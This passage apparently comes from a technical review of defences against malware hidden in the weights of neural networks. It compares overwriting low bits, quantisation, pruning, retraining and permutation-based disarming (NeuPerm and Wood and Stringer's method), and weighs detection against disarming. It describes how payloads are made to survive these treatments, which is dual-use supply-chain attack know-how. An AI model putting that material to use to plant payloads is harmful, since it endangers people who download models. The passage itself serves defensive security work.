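The milder treatments probably did almost no harm to VGG19, although its reported score fell by four points and Dubin concludes that it is unusually sensitive. The untreated model scored 74.22%, and the score was 70.13% after Dubin replaced one bit per weight, which changes a weight by at most one part in eight million. Replacing ten bits did no further harm. Infected copies that Dubin had not disarmed also scored 70.13% or 70.14%, with the payload in 4 or 12 bits. The 74.22% figure therefore probably came from a different version of the model or a different test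 setup.

This is an inference that only a repeat of the measurement could confirm. Inception shows the same pattern on a tiny scale. It scored 70.06% untreated, and 70.08% both after a one-bit replacement and when infected in four bits and left alone.

Disarming a model does not repair the damage a payload has done to it. Embedding the ransomware in all 23 bits cut ResNet-101's accuracy to 6.06%, and it stayed there after the milder treatments.

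### How 8-bit quantisation removes low bits

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a limited set of evenly spaced values. In the version that Dubin describes, the spacing depends on *a*, the largest absolute value among the weights:

step = 2*a* / 256.

The program divides each weight *w* by the step and rounds the result to a whole number:

*q* = round(*w* / step), limited to the range −128 to 127.

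The file stores *q*, and the model uses *q* × step in place of the original weight. If the largest weight is 0.5, the step is 1/256, or about 0.0039.

| Original weight | Weight ÷ step | Stored number | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76.8 | 77 | 0.3008 |
| −0.02 | −5.12 | −5 | −0.0195 |
| 0.0078125 | 2 | 2 | 0.0078125 |
| 0.001 | 0.256 | 0 | 0 |

The third weight is Dubin's example of a real weight. Overwriting its lowest 12 bits adds at most 0.0000038, about a thousandth of a step, so the stored number is 2 with or without the payload. Rounding removes fine detail but keeps each weight's sign and rough size, unless the weight is so small that it rounds to zero.

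Rounding preserves more bits in large weights than in small ones. In a weight of 0.3, the 19th bit from the end is worth 0.0078, or two rounding steps, so data stored there could survive. In a weight of 0.02, the same bit is worth an eighth of a step and would usually be lost. Overwriting, by contrast, removes the same number of bits from every weight.

One unusually large weight can also make the rounding too coarse. If the largest weight were 5 instead of 0.5, the step would be 0.039, and every weight between −0.0195 and 0.0195 would become zero. Many quantisation methods avoid this by using a separate step for each small group of weights. Others use sample data to choose the rounding, but Dubin notes that a receiver often has only the model.

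Many developers would quantise a model anyway to save memory. Both studies of low-bit tolerance recommend smaller formats for this kind of model. Even converting from 32 bits to 16 removes 13 mantissa bits from each weight in the standard 16-bit format, or 16 in bfloat16.

Rounding the weights to a smaller format only helps if the model arrives in a larger format than the receiver needs. If an attacker hid the payload in 8-bit weights, saving them again in the same format would leave the payload intact.

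### Testing the claim of 100% prevention

Dubin reports that the treatments prevented 100% of the attacks, because the malware could not be extracted from any treated model. But these payloads had no error correction, and a program usually fails if even a few of its bytes are wrong, so a treatment could pass the test by damaging the payload very slightly.

The damage was sometimes slight. The next table shows what share of a payload's bits would be wrong, on average, if the treatment replaced the lowest bits of each weight. About half of the new random bits match the old ones by chance. (Dubin's description could also mean bits in random positions, but replacing ten of those would often hit the high mantissa bits and would probably have harmed accuracy.)

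| Payload bits per weight | 1 bit replaced | 5 bits replaced | 10 bits replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 4% | 21% | 42% |
| 23 | 2% | 11% | 22% |

When 50% of the extracted bits are wrong, the extractor does no better than random guessing, and nothing is left of the payload. Any lower error rate means that part of the payload is intact. For example, replacing one bit of a 12-bit payload leaves the other 11 unchanged.

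An error-correcting code can repair damage of this kind. The simplest code stores three copies of every bit and takes a majority vote. If 4% of the stored bits are wrong at random, the vote goes wrong only when at least two of the three copies are wrong. The chance of that is

3 × 0.04² − 2 × 0.04³ ≈ 0.5%.

Storing more copies or using a better error-correcting code can bring the errors down to zero. Three copies take three times as much space, but large models have plenty. When half of the stored bits are wrong, however, a majority vote among the copies is no better than chance, no matter how many there are. A treatment should therefore be judged by how close it comes to making 50% of the bits wrong, which is a much stronger test than whether one fragile program still runs.

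### Overwriting every low bit

*GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to four transformers, two for text and two for images. It replaced the lowest 19 bits of every 32-bit weight in the main layers with a pattern that did not depend on the payload.

If an extractor reads only bits that the defender has replaced, it recovers the defender's pattern. That pattern contains no information about the payload, so no error-correcting code can help. In the notation of information theory, if *P* is the payload and *P̂* is what the extractor recovers, their mutual information is zero:

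*I*(*P*; *P̂*) = 0.

GrayShield takes its pattern from a Gray code, an ordering of binary numbers in which neighbours differ by one bit. Foundjem and colleagues say that erasing the payload requires neither this code nor a secret key. A repeated fixed pattern also erases it, although it shifted the overall distribution of the weights about 25 times as much as the Gray code pattern did.

They compared GrayShield with other treatments, using two real pieces of malware. They stored each payload plainly, as repeated copies, in a scrambled order, or with Reed–Solomon, a standard error-correcting code. The table shows some of the results for four combinations of model and malware.

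| Treatment | Wrong bits, plain payload | Wrong bits, five copies | Accuracy lost (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrayShield, 19 bits | 49.5% | 50.2% | −0.10 | 0.05 s |
| 8-bit quantisation | 50.0% | 50.1% | 0.17 | 0.9 s |
| Fine-tuning | 45.2% | 46.3% | 0.45 | 13 s |
| Adding random noise | 37.5% | 40.3% | −0.04 | 0.6 s |
| Flipping scattered bits | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 2.6 s |

When the treatment flipped scattered bits, storing five copies of the payload cut the share of wrong bits from 2.7% to 0.2%, so error correction can defeat a weak treatment. Overwriting and quantisation made 50% of the bits wrong for every way of storing the payload.

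Noise did worse because it was too small to change all 19 bits. In a weight of 0.05, flipping the highest of those bits changes the value by about 0.001, ten times the typical size of the strongest noise in the tests.

The accuracy figures are rough because Foundjem and colleagues tested each model on 512 examples, so a single example changes the accuracy by 0.2 points. The results rule out a collapse in accuracy, but not a loss of a few tenths of a point. Overwriting is fast enough to be practical. At the same rate, overwriting a model with seven billion weights would take about five seconds, less than reading it from disk.

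The guarantee covers only the bits that the defender replaces. By default, GrayShield skips the layers that turn words into numbers and those that produce the final answer. In BERT, one of the text models, it treats about 85 million of 110 million weights. At four bits each, the remaining 25 million could hold 12.5 MB of hidden data. The defender can treat those layers too, after checking how this affects accuracy.

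Malware in the higher bits is harder to destroy without damaging the model. At 23 bits per weight, the larger piece of malware, a 9 MB program, would fill only about 4% of the weights that GrayShield treats in BERT. When Foundjem and colleagues hid payloads this way in the four models, the worst loss of accuracy at any depth was 0.78 points. A defender doesn't know which weights the attacker used and would have to overwrite 23 bits in all of them, which ruined most of Dubin's classifiers. The principle that a defender can overwrite whatever an attacker can therefore doesn't hold when the attacker changes a few weights heavily, because the defender has to change all the weights and so can change each one only slightly.

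Foundjem and colleagues tested only 32-bit weights, but most language models use 16-bit weights. Overwriting 19 of the 23 mantissa bits in a 32-bit weight leaves four. Leaving four in a 16-bit weight would mean overwriting six bits in the standard format or three in bfloat16. The relative change to each weight would be about the same, so the effect on accuracy might also be similar, but this needs testing.

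Some evidence suggests that language models would tolerate having the low bits of their weights overwritten. Tan and colleagues changed one layer at a time and found that most layers could have ten low bits of their 16-bit weights changed before performance dropped sharply. Changing every layer at once would do more damage.

### Pruning and retraining

Developers prune a network, setting some of its weights (normally the smallest) to zero, so that it takes less computation to run. Retraining trains the network further, which adjusts its weights slightly. Both destroy simple payloads hidden in the weights' lowest bits fairly easily, because any change to a weight tends to scramble those bits.

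*Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) tests both on MaleficNet payloads, which are spread over many weights and protected by error correction. The payloads ranged from 100 bytes to 10 kB and were hidden in five sizes of ResNet, trained to sort small pictures into ten classes.

| Treatment | Networks in which it destroyed the payload | Share of original accuracy kept |
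|---|---|---|
| Pruning 5–50% of weights | 0 of 5 | 97–100% |
| Pruning 75% | 3 of 5 | 76–93% |
| Pruning 90% | 4 of 5 | 13–43% |
| Pruning 95% | 4 of 5 | 13–22% |
| Retraining for 1, 5 or 25 epochs | 0 of 5 each time | 97–100% |
| Retraining for 50 epochs | 1 of 5 | 99–100% |

Retraining worked in only one of 20 cases, on ResNet-50 after 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Pruning worked only when it removed at least 75% of the weights. At 75%, it worked in three networks, which kept only 76% to 79% of their accuracy. In ResNet-18, the payload survived even 95% pruning, which left the network barely better than guessing.

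Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues explain that pruning and retraining do not change the weights enough to make the error correction fail. Pruning half of the weights leaves the others unchanged, and the removed ones were already close to zero. The payloads in these tests were also small, which left more room for redundancy. A payload of several megabytes in the same networks might be easier to destroy.

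Some kinds of fine-tuning don't change the original weights. Tan and colleagues tested two low-compute methods on language models. LoRA, which trains a small set of adjustments to the weights, destroyed plain low-bit payloads. P-tuning, which trains an extra input to the model, left every payload intact. Fine-tuning a downloaded model therefore doesn't necessarily remove malware hidden in it.

A more thorough option is distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one's answers. The new network has its own weights, so the payload does not carry over. But Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues report that the developers of MaleficNet considered distillation impractical as a defence because it takes about as much computing power as training from scratch.

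### Payloads that survive quantisation

A payload spread over many weights can survive quantisation, even though quantisation changes nearly every weight, because it does not depend on the exact value of any one of them. With a step of 0.0039, rounding typically moves a weight up or down by about 0.001. Averaged over 10,000 weights, these errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.00001, so a small but consistent adjustment to all 10,000 would still show in the average.

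Tan and colleagues tested this on four language models with 4 to 13 billion weights. They used twelve pieces of malware, each up to 1.9 MB, and compared several ways of storing them, including their own method, MEASER. The table shows the share of wrong bits after quantisation with one 8-bit and three 4-bit methods, and after fine-tuning with LoRA.

| How the payload was stored | 8-bit | 4-bit | LoRA |
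|---|---|---|---|
| In the lowest bits | 46–49% | 49–50% | 49–50% |
| In the highest bits | 9–12% | 40–48% | 25–38% |
| With a simple error-correcting code and extra copies | 10–16% | 11–25% | 12–20% |
| MaleficNet | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEASER | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Quantisation destroyed the plain payloads in the low bits, as it did in Dubin's experiments. 8-bit quantisation left many of the highest bits intact, because it keeps each weight's sign and rough size. The two methods that combine spreading with strong error correction lost no data, even under 4-bit quantisation.

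The MaleficNet result is less alarming than it looks because the infected language models kept less than 1% of their performance on Tan and colleagues' combined measure of accuracy and fluency, too little to be worth using. This may be partly because they measured performance with the malware repeated throughout the model, and a single small payload would probably do less harm. MEASER is the greater concern because the models it infected kept more than 97% of their performance.

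In Tan and colleagues' attack, the extractor comes inside a pickle file, so rebuilding the file would remove it. The result matters more to someone worried about an extractor already on the machine.

Quantisation can also fail to stop stolen data from leaving an organisation. A program with many wrong bits is useless, but a picture with some errors may still be readable. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026) reports that medical images hidden in a model's weights remained recognisable after fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation. At 4 bits, their quality declined gradually.

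Small secrets are even harder to remove, because an attacker can repeat them many times. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) hid a model's training settings, such as its learning rate, in its weights. They report that this data survives fine-tuning, pruning and resetting the lowest bits. This is direct evidence that overwriting low bits can fail, although a few settings take up far less space than malware.

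Nobody seems to have tested GrayShield on payloads from MaleficNet or MEASER. These payloads would probably survive, since overwriting 19 bits changes most weights less than 4-bit quantisation does. A defender who only changed the weights' values might have to change them so much to destroy the payloads that the model became useless. Reordering the weights avoids this problem because it doesn't change their values, and Wood and Stringer found that it affected a model's performance less than quantisation levels considered "near lossless".

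## Reordering the weights without changing the model's function

Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with all their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. The swap moves weights to different places in the file, so an extractor that looks for a payload in particular places reads the wrong numbers.

Reordering a model's weights has almost no effect on its output but destroys MaleficNet payloads, which can survive retraining, pruning and 4-bit quantisation. The main difficulty is that the receiver needs a tool that accounts for how the model's layers are connected.

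### An example with three hidden units

Take a small network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its two weights, adds its bias and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an output weight and adds up the products. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the three units give these results:

| Unit | Input weights | Bias | Result | Output weight |
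|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 5 |
| B | 3, −1 | 1 | 6 − 1 + 1 = 6 | −2 |
| C | −1, 3 | 2 | −2 + 3 + 2 = 3 | 1 |

The output is 5 × 4 − 2 × 6 + 1 × 3 = 11.

Now suppose the receiver stores the units in the order B, C, A. The hidden layer's results become 6, 3, 4. If the receiver puts the output weights in the same order, the output is −2 × 6 + 1 × 3 + 5 × 4, which is still 11. With the output weights in their old order, it would be 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 28, so the receiver has to reorder both layers in the same way.

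The file stores the numbers one after another:

| | Input weights | Biases | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 3, −1, −1, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 5, −2, 1 |
| After | 3, −1, −1, 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 5 |

Each of the 12 places now holds a different number, although the network calculates the same function.

### The general rule

Let *W*₁ be the table of input weights, with one row for each hidden unit, and *b*₁ the list of biases. Let *W*₂ be the next layer's weights, with one column for each hidden unit, and *b*₂ its biases. If σ is the simple function that each unit applies, the network computes

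*y* = *W*₂ σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂.

A permutation matrix *P* puts a list in a new order, and its transpose *P*ᵀ restores the old one. The receiver replaces *W*₁ with *PW*₁, *b*₁ with *Pb*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*P*ᵀ. The new network computes

*W*₂*P*ᵀ σ(*PW*₁*x* + *Pb*₁) + *b*₂ = *W*₂*P*ᵀ*P* σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = *y*.

The first step works because σ acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before or after σ gives the same result. In the second step, *P*ᵀ and *P* cancel out.

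The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines this kind of symmetry as a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input. This gives reordering an advantage over overwriting or rounding the weights, because a receiver can only measure how those affect quality by testing the model on examples.

A layer of *n* units has *n*! possible orders, so three units have six. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a simple network with several hidden layers has at least as many orders as the product of the numbers for each layer. TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, has blocks of 5,632 hidden units, and the number of ways to order the units in one block has more than 18,000 digits.

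An image classifier's convolutional layers have small filters in place of hidden units. The receiver can reorder whole filters but not the numbers inside one, because reordering those numbers would produce a different filter.

### Why error correction does not help

An error-correcting code repairs values that have changed but are still in their expected positions. For example, an extractor might recover a bit by reading three copies from fixed positions and taking a majority vote. After a reordering, those positions hold three unrelated bits, so the vote is no better than chance.

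Spreading each hidden bit over many weights does not help the attacker either. Suppose an attacker has nudged 10,000 weights up or down by the same tiny amount, in a pattern available to the extractor. If the weights are in their original order, the extractor can line them up with the pattern and add up all 10,000 nudges. After a random reordering, the nudges mostly cancel out, typically leaving a total equal to about 100 nudges. Retraining and rounding don't change the order of the weights, so the pattern still lines up.

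### The test on five image classifiers

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also tried reordering on the five ResNets in which pruning and retraining had mostly failed. Reordering corrupted the MaleficNet payloads of 100, 1,024 and 10,240 bytes in all five networks without reducing accuracy.

Their program reorders each layer's units and adds a step that restores the results to their original order before the next layer uses them. In the three-unit example, the added step would turn 6, 3, 4 back into 4, 6, 3. This works with many network designs because the following layers always receive results in the original order. But the computer has to repeat the step at every reordered layer each time the model runs.

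| Network | Extra loading time | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70 ms | 26% |
| ResNet-34 | 124 ms | 35% |
| ResNet-50 | 146 ms | 41% |
| ResNet-101 | 259 ms | 45% |
| ResNet-152 | 356 ms | 48% |

The loading delay hardly matters, but the running cost might. A job that used to take ten hours would take between 12.6 and 14.8.

Reordering fewer weights reduces the running time. In the larger networks, reordering about 25% of the weights was enough to corrupt the payload, while the smaller ones typically needed about 75%. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues still recommend reordering as many weights as running time allows, because someone may be able to reconstruct a partly corrupted payload.

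### Folding the reordering into the next layer

The receiver can avoid most or all of the extra work each time the model runs by reordering the next layer's columns once, as in the three-unit example. The result is an ordinary model file of the same size, and the model runs at the same speed.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues mention reordering the weights but consider it less secure, because an attacker could write an extractor that tries several orders. This is not a serious objection for most layers. Even the narrowest convolutional layers of a standard ResNet have 64 filters, which can be arranged in about 10^89 orders, far too many to try. The objection is more serious for layers with only a few parts to reorder, such as the attention layers of some language models.

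### NeuPerm

Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *NeuPerm*, choose a separate random order for each suitable layer and fold the reordering into the next layer. They could not reorder some layers because of residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The addition matches numbers by position, so the input and output must be in the same order. NeuPerm therefore reorders units only between these additions.

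The table shows the share of weights it moved and each model's score before and after. For the four image classifiers, the score is accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs. For the language model Llama-3.2-1B, the score is a measure of correct answers on SQuAD, a reading test.

| Model | Weights moved | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 76% | 74.434 | 74.434 |
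| ResNet50 | 80% | 80.844 | 80.844 |
| ResNet101 | 88% | 81.904 | 81.904 |
| VGG11 | 100% | 69.046 | 69.044 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 60% | 18.09 | 18.01 |

The drop for VGG11 amounts to one image in 50,000. The result for Llama is less informative because the model already scored so badly on the test. Random noise strong enough to cut ResNet50's accuracy from 81% to 49% raised Llama's average score to 22, so this test is a poor way to detect damage.

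To test whether NeuPerm destroys payloads, Gilkarov and Dubin recreated MaleficNet models with nine real pieces of malware. They measured the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the payload with the strength of everything that obscures it. MaleficNet's developers had shown that extraction fails when this ratio is below 1.

| Models | Ratio before | Ratio after NeuPerm |
|---|---|---|
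| ImageNet classifiers | 1.3 to 8.1 | −56.1 to −8.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.9 to 7.8 | −2.1 to −0.9 |

By this measure, NeuPerm worked in every case, while weak random noise had no effect. Noise strong enough to disrupt the payloads reduced all four classifiers to guessing. After NeuPerm, however, the ratios for Llama were much closer to the threshold, probably because NeuPerm had left about 40% of the model's weights in place. In the classifiers, versions of NeuPerm that moved less than 40% of the weights did not fully disrupt the payload.

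A ratio for a whole model is also of little use for judging a payload that an attacker has put only in the weights NeuPerm leaves in place. Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge that their method has no effect on a payload small enough to fit in those weights.

### Reaching every weight of a language model

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 2,048 entries in TinyLlama. Each layer takes this list as input, calculates changes and adds them to the list through a residual connection, so all the layers must use the same order for the entries. NeuPerm does not change that order, so it cannot move the embedding weights.

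Wood and Stringer change the order of the list throughout the model at once. If *z* is the list and *F*(*z*) the changes that a layer calculates, the layer passes on *z* + *F*(*z*). They rearrange the layer's weights to get a new function *F*′ for which *F*′(*Pz*) = *P F*(*z*). Then

*Pz* + *F*′(*Pz*) = *P*(*z* + *F*(*z*)).

Each layer receives and passes on the list in the new order. The final layer turns the list into predictions, and rearranging its weights to match cancels the reordering.

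The idea comes from *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* by Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), who used reordering to mark copies of a model so that its owner could trace leaks. Their timings suggest that reordering is fast. On two processor cores without a graphics card, reordering the attention heads and hidden units took 3.5 seconds for a model with seven billion weights and 37 seconds for one with 70 billion. Reordering the embeddings as well would take somewhat longer.

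Wood and Stringer also reorder the hidden units inside each MLP, the part of a layer that works like the three-unit example. The shared reordering is enough to remove payloads hidden by older methods, but it leaves the order of the MLP units unchanged, and a payload can be stored in that order too. To test both reorderings together, they stored a 704 kB picture in the order of Mistral 7B's weights. They recovered the picture perfectly before reordering the model, but it was gone afterward.

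They also compared their method with NeuPerm on TinyLlama, hiding each payload in a single table of weights. The percentages are the share of about 100 trials in which reordering made the payload unrecoverable.

| Location of the payload | NeuPerm, MaleficNet | NeuPerm, small payload in low bits | NeuPerm, large payload in low bits | Wood and Stringer, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
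| MLPs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attention | 77% | 77% | 98% | 100% |

The zeros are expected because NeuPerm does not change the embeddings. The failures in attention happen because a random reordering sometimes leaves part of a model in its original position.

Wood and Stringer conclude that their method stops all known ways of hiding malware in weights. For most of these, they argue that it works because the extractor needs the data in fixed places. They did not test MEASER, which survived quantisation in language models. MEASER should also fail if its extractor depends on fixed places, but this needs checking.

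### Why derangements are safer than random orders

Attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, consists of several units called heads. In TinyLlama, the heads in each layer form four groups, and heads in the same group share some weights. NeuPerm moves whole groups, so each layer's groups have only 24 possible orders.

| Groups left in place | Number of orders |
|---|---|
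| 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 |

Exactly three groups cannot stay in place, because the fourth would have nowhere else to go.

A small payload in the low bits of one group survives whenever that group stays in place, which happens in six of the 24 orders. NeuPerm should therefore destroy it 75% of the time, close to the measured 77%. The MaleficNet payload survived when at least two groups stayed in place, which happens in seven of the 24 orders. A large payload without error correction occupied all four groups, so it survived only if none of them moved.

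All the bits in a group move together, so a payload in one of four groups has a 25% chance of staying in place, whether it has ten bits or 1,000. Gilkarov and Dubin had calculated that such failures would be extremely rare, but their calculation assumes that the bits move independently. If each of 1,000 bits independently had a 99% chance of staying in place, the chance that all of them stayed would be only 0.004%.

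Wood and Stringer solve this by using only derangements, which are orders that leave nothing in its original place. With four groups, they choose from the nine orders in the top row of the table. Their program draws random orders and discards about 63% of them, so it needs fewer than three draws on average. In attention, the shared reordering also moves the weights within each group.

Random reordering is safer when a layer has more groups, but even eight groups are too few. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B has eight per layer, and a small payload in one of them would still survive 12.5% of the time.

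### Why the output still drifts

Reordering still changes the output slightly. A reordered layer adds the same products in a different order, and because computers round after each step, the order can affect the total. These small differences build up from layer to layer. A forum summary of Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to such a large number, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1.

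Wood and Stringer confirmed this by running TinyLlama at different precisions. In bfloat16, the reordered model and the original chose the same most likely next token 98.8% of the time. In 32-bit arithmetic, they agreed every time. A receiver who needs nearly identical output can therefore run the reordered model in 32 bits, which takes twice the memory.

The next table compares reordering with quantisation on 500 sentences from Wikipedia. Divergence here is the same kind of measure as Cachin's, applied to the two models' next-token probabilities, and lower is better. Q8_0 and Q6_K are 8-bit and 6-bit GGUF formats, and LLM.int8() is another 8-bit method. The reordering figures are the worst of five trials.

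| Change to the model | TinyLlama, same top token | TinyLlama, divergence | Mistral 7B, same top token | Mistral 7B, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 98.69% | 0.0006 | 98.61% | 0.0019 |
| Q8_0 | 97.60% | 0.0021 | 98.43% | 0.0010 |
| LLM.int8() | 93.22% | 0.0163 | 94.93% | 0.0094 |
| Q6_K | 94.60% | 0.0213 | 95.11% | 0.1028 |

On TinyLlama, reordering changed the output less than any of the quantisation methods. On Mistral 7B, it preserved slightly more of the top tokens than Q8_0 quantisation but had almost twice the divergence. On two other models, with 8 and 22 billion weights, reordering had about half the divergence of Q8_0.

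The drift is small enough for most uses, but the reordered model's answers will not always be identical to the original's. At 98.7% agreement, it would rank a different token first at about six or seven places in a 500-token text. Once one token in an answer differs, the rest may diverge. A receiver who has to validate a model for medical use, for example, should reorder it first and validate the reordered version.

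Fernandez and colleagues found that only 0.2% of predicted tokens changed in a different language model. They may have used the standard 16-bit format, which is more precise than bfloat16.

### What the tool has to know

A reordering tool must account for which weights each part of the model shares with the others. A new architecture may need new code, although Wood and Stringer think a program could work out the connections automatically for many models. If the tool mishandles a connection, the output will usually be obviously wrong, as in the three-unit example. After removing any code from the file, the receiver can check the reordering by comparing the outputs of the original and reordered models on the same inputs in 32-bit arithmetic.

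The shared reordering does not move the attention-layer biases in GPT-OSS, a family of language models from OpenAI. GPT-OSS also has biases in its router, which selects which of several groups of MLP weights, called experts, should process each token. Wood and Stringer move these biases by reordering the attention groups and the experts. Many models also encode each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers inside each attention head, and Fernandez and colleagues explain that this limits reordering within a head. Some of the biases can therefore move only with their whole head, but they make up a tiny share of the model, so they could hold only a small payload.

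Other designs have little or no symmetry to use. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) gives as examples some sparse networks, in which many connections are missing, and networks with certain residual connections. An attacker could choose such a model, though Gilkarov and Dubin note that these designs are not popular. If the tool cannot reorder the weights in every large table, the receiver should not count the model as disarmed.

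Quantised models can also be difficult to reorder. Wood and Stringer measured drift in 16-bit or more precise arithmetic, but in many quantised files, small groups of neighbouring weights share a rounding step. Reordering can split these groups, so the receiver may have to expand the weights to 16 bits, reorder them and quantise them again, which may reduce the model's quality somewhat. If the publisher offers the full-precision model, it is better to reorder that and then quantise it.

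An adapter trained for the original model will not work with the reordered one. The receiver can merge the adapter into the weights before reordering them.

A company would need either permission to use the *NeuPerm* code or a different tool. According to the code's GitHub page (danigil's *NeuPerm*), the work is the subject of a patent request, and the code may be used only for non-commercial purposes and without modification.

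Reordering may not work forever. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a hidden ownership mark that survives reordering, and *Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) recovers the original order by comparing a reordered model with the original.

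## Choosing between detection and disarming

The right method depends on where a payload could be. Detection takes little compute and works fairly well for payloads outside the weights, and rebuilding the file removes most of what it misses. For payloads inside the weights, detection is unreliable, and disarming works much better if the tool covers the whole model. Most receivers should therefore check every file and rebuild any that they cannot trace to a publisher they trust. They need to alter the weights only if an extractor could reach the machine by another route.

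### The dispute between researchers

In 2023, Dubin argued that companies and hubs should disarm every model, even though this might slightly reduce quality for every user, because nobody can be certain whether a model is infected or rely on a detector to catch every infection.

A year later, Gilkarov and Dubin argued for detection because a receiver who only filters out suspicious models leaves the others unaltered, which avoids side effects. They also pointed out that error correction can protect a payload against alteration, as it does in MaleficNet. That was a good objection to the disarming methods of the time, which overwrote, rounded or retrained the weights. It is weaker now that reordering destroys MaleficNet payloads, and the same two researchers published a reordering method in 2025. A payload that resists alteration is also not necessarily easier to detect.

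Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues prefer removing hidden data to trying to detect it. Steganalysis works only if clean files share some property that hidden data disturbs, and such properties are harder to identify in weights than in pictures. They wrote that no public method could detect malware in a network's weights. Their claim leaves out Model X-Ray's results on heavily altered image classifiers, but it is close to the truth for payloads of ordinary size.

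They add that reordering would force attackers to put their malware somewhere else, where ordinary scanners are more likely to find it. This is a good reason to use both reordering and scanning.

Wood and Stringer conclude that "a defender cannot rely on detection" and recommend reordering every model from an untrusted source, because reordering removes a payload whether or not anyone could have detected it. Their recommendation is convincing for any model that their tool can handle and the receiver can load safely.

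### False alarms when infected models are rare

Suppose that a share *p* of all models is infected, and that a detector has a miss rate *m* and a false alarm rate *f*. The share of its alarms that are real is

*p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The Malspark scan found five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 32,700 of the clean repositories. Even if it caught all five malicious models, only about one alarm in 6,500 would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, investigating them all would take one person about 5,500 hours, or three years of full-time work.

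The five known cases are not a count of payloads in weights. Düzgün looked for harmful templates and leftover bytes in GGUF files but did not examine the weight values. Nobody knows how many public models have malware in their weights, and there may be none. Ali and Case looked for harmful behaviour of all kinds and found about one malicious model in 2,100.

The table shows how many false alarms a detector would raise for each infected model at different false alarm rates, assuming it detects every infected model.

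| Share of models infected | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 655,000 (Malspark) | 6,500 | 650 | 65 |
| 1 in 2,100 (Ali and Case) | 21 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100 (uploads that already look suspicious) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A detector is therefore much more useful on models that have already aroused suspicion. In the Malspark case, Cornelißen notes that the Mir2k account was new and had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to appear soon. A hub could use signs like these to decide which models to examine more closely.

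The same problem affects other security alarms. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a paper on messages that language models hide in text, cites Axelsson's 2000 work on how the rarity of attacks affects the usefulness of intrusion alerts. The paper recommends publishing the false alarm rate at the chosen threshold alongside any overall score. Anyone buying a detector for model weights should ask for that false alarm rate too.

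Hubs already have more warnings than people can easily investigate. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI examined more than four million models on Hugging Face and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, though these counts don't show how many were malicious. Reviewing the 51,700 models at ten minutes each would take about 8,600 hours.

Narrower checks can do much better. According to its PyPI page, one program that checks chat templates reported failures in 28 repositories, and a review found no false alarms. In 24 of them, the template could run commands in a vulnerable loader, and the other four were tests or research examples. These are the developer's own figures, and the program could not examine another 1,118 repositories.

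False alarms matter less to a company that downloads 200 models a year. A false alarm rate of 1% would mean about two a year, and the company could deal with each by choosing another model or getting a copy from the original developer. At 30%, the highest rate consistent with Model X-Ray's best overall score, it would have about 60.

### Silent failures and side effects

Disarming raises no false alarms, because it does not decide which models are infected. But a strict tool can still reject a clean model, which is just as inconvenient for the receiver. *PickleBall* (2025) examined Hugging Face repositories that offer models only as pickles, which together have more than 400 million downloads a month. PyTorch's restricted loader rejected at least one model in 15% of these repositories.

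A more serious problem is that disarming can fail without anyone noticing. By trying to recover test payloads, Wood and Stringer showed that a model treated with NeuPerm works normally even if a payload in its embeddings is still intact. Detectors also fail silently, but people may take fewer precautions with a model they believe is disarmed. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues warn that a method that works today may fail against new ways of hiding data.

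If a hub reordered every model to stop five infected ones, it would alter about 650,000 clean models for each infected one. Most users would not notice the side effects, but outputs change more in some models than in others. Wood and Stringer found that reordering GPT-OSS-20B, whose layers contain many separate experts, changed the most likely next token at 3.1% of positions in the worst of five trials. The figure for TinyLlama and Mistral 7B was about 1.3% to 1.4%.

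Reordering every model on a hub would also stop existing adapters from working and make it harder to trace which models came from which. A company that reorders one model for its own use avoids both problems if it merges any adapter into the model first.

### Time and storage

According to Faisal, the GGUF repositories on Hugging Face hold 2.56 petabytes of weights. One stream reading 1 GB per second would need

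2.56 × 10^15 / 10^9 = 2.56 million seconds,

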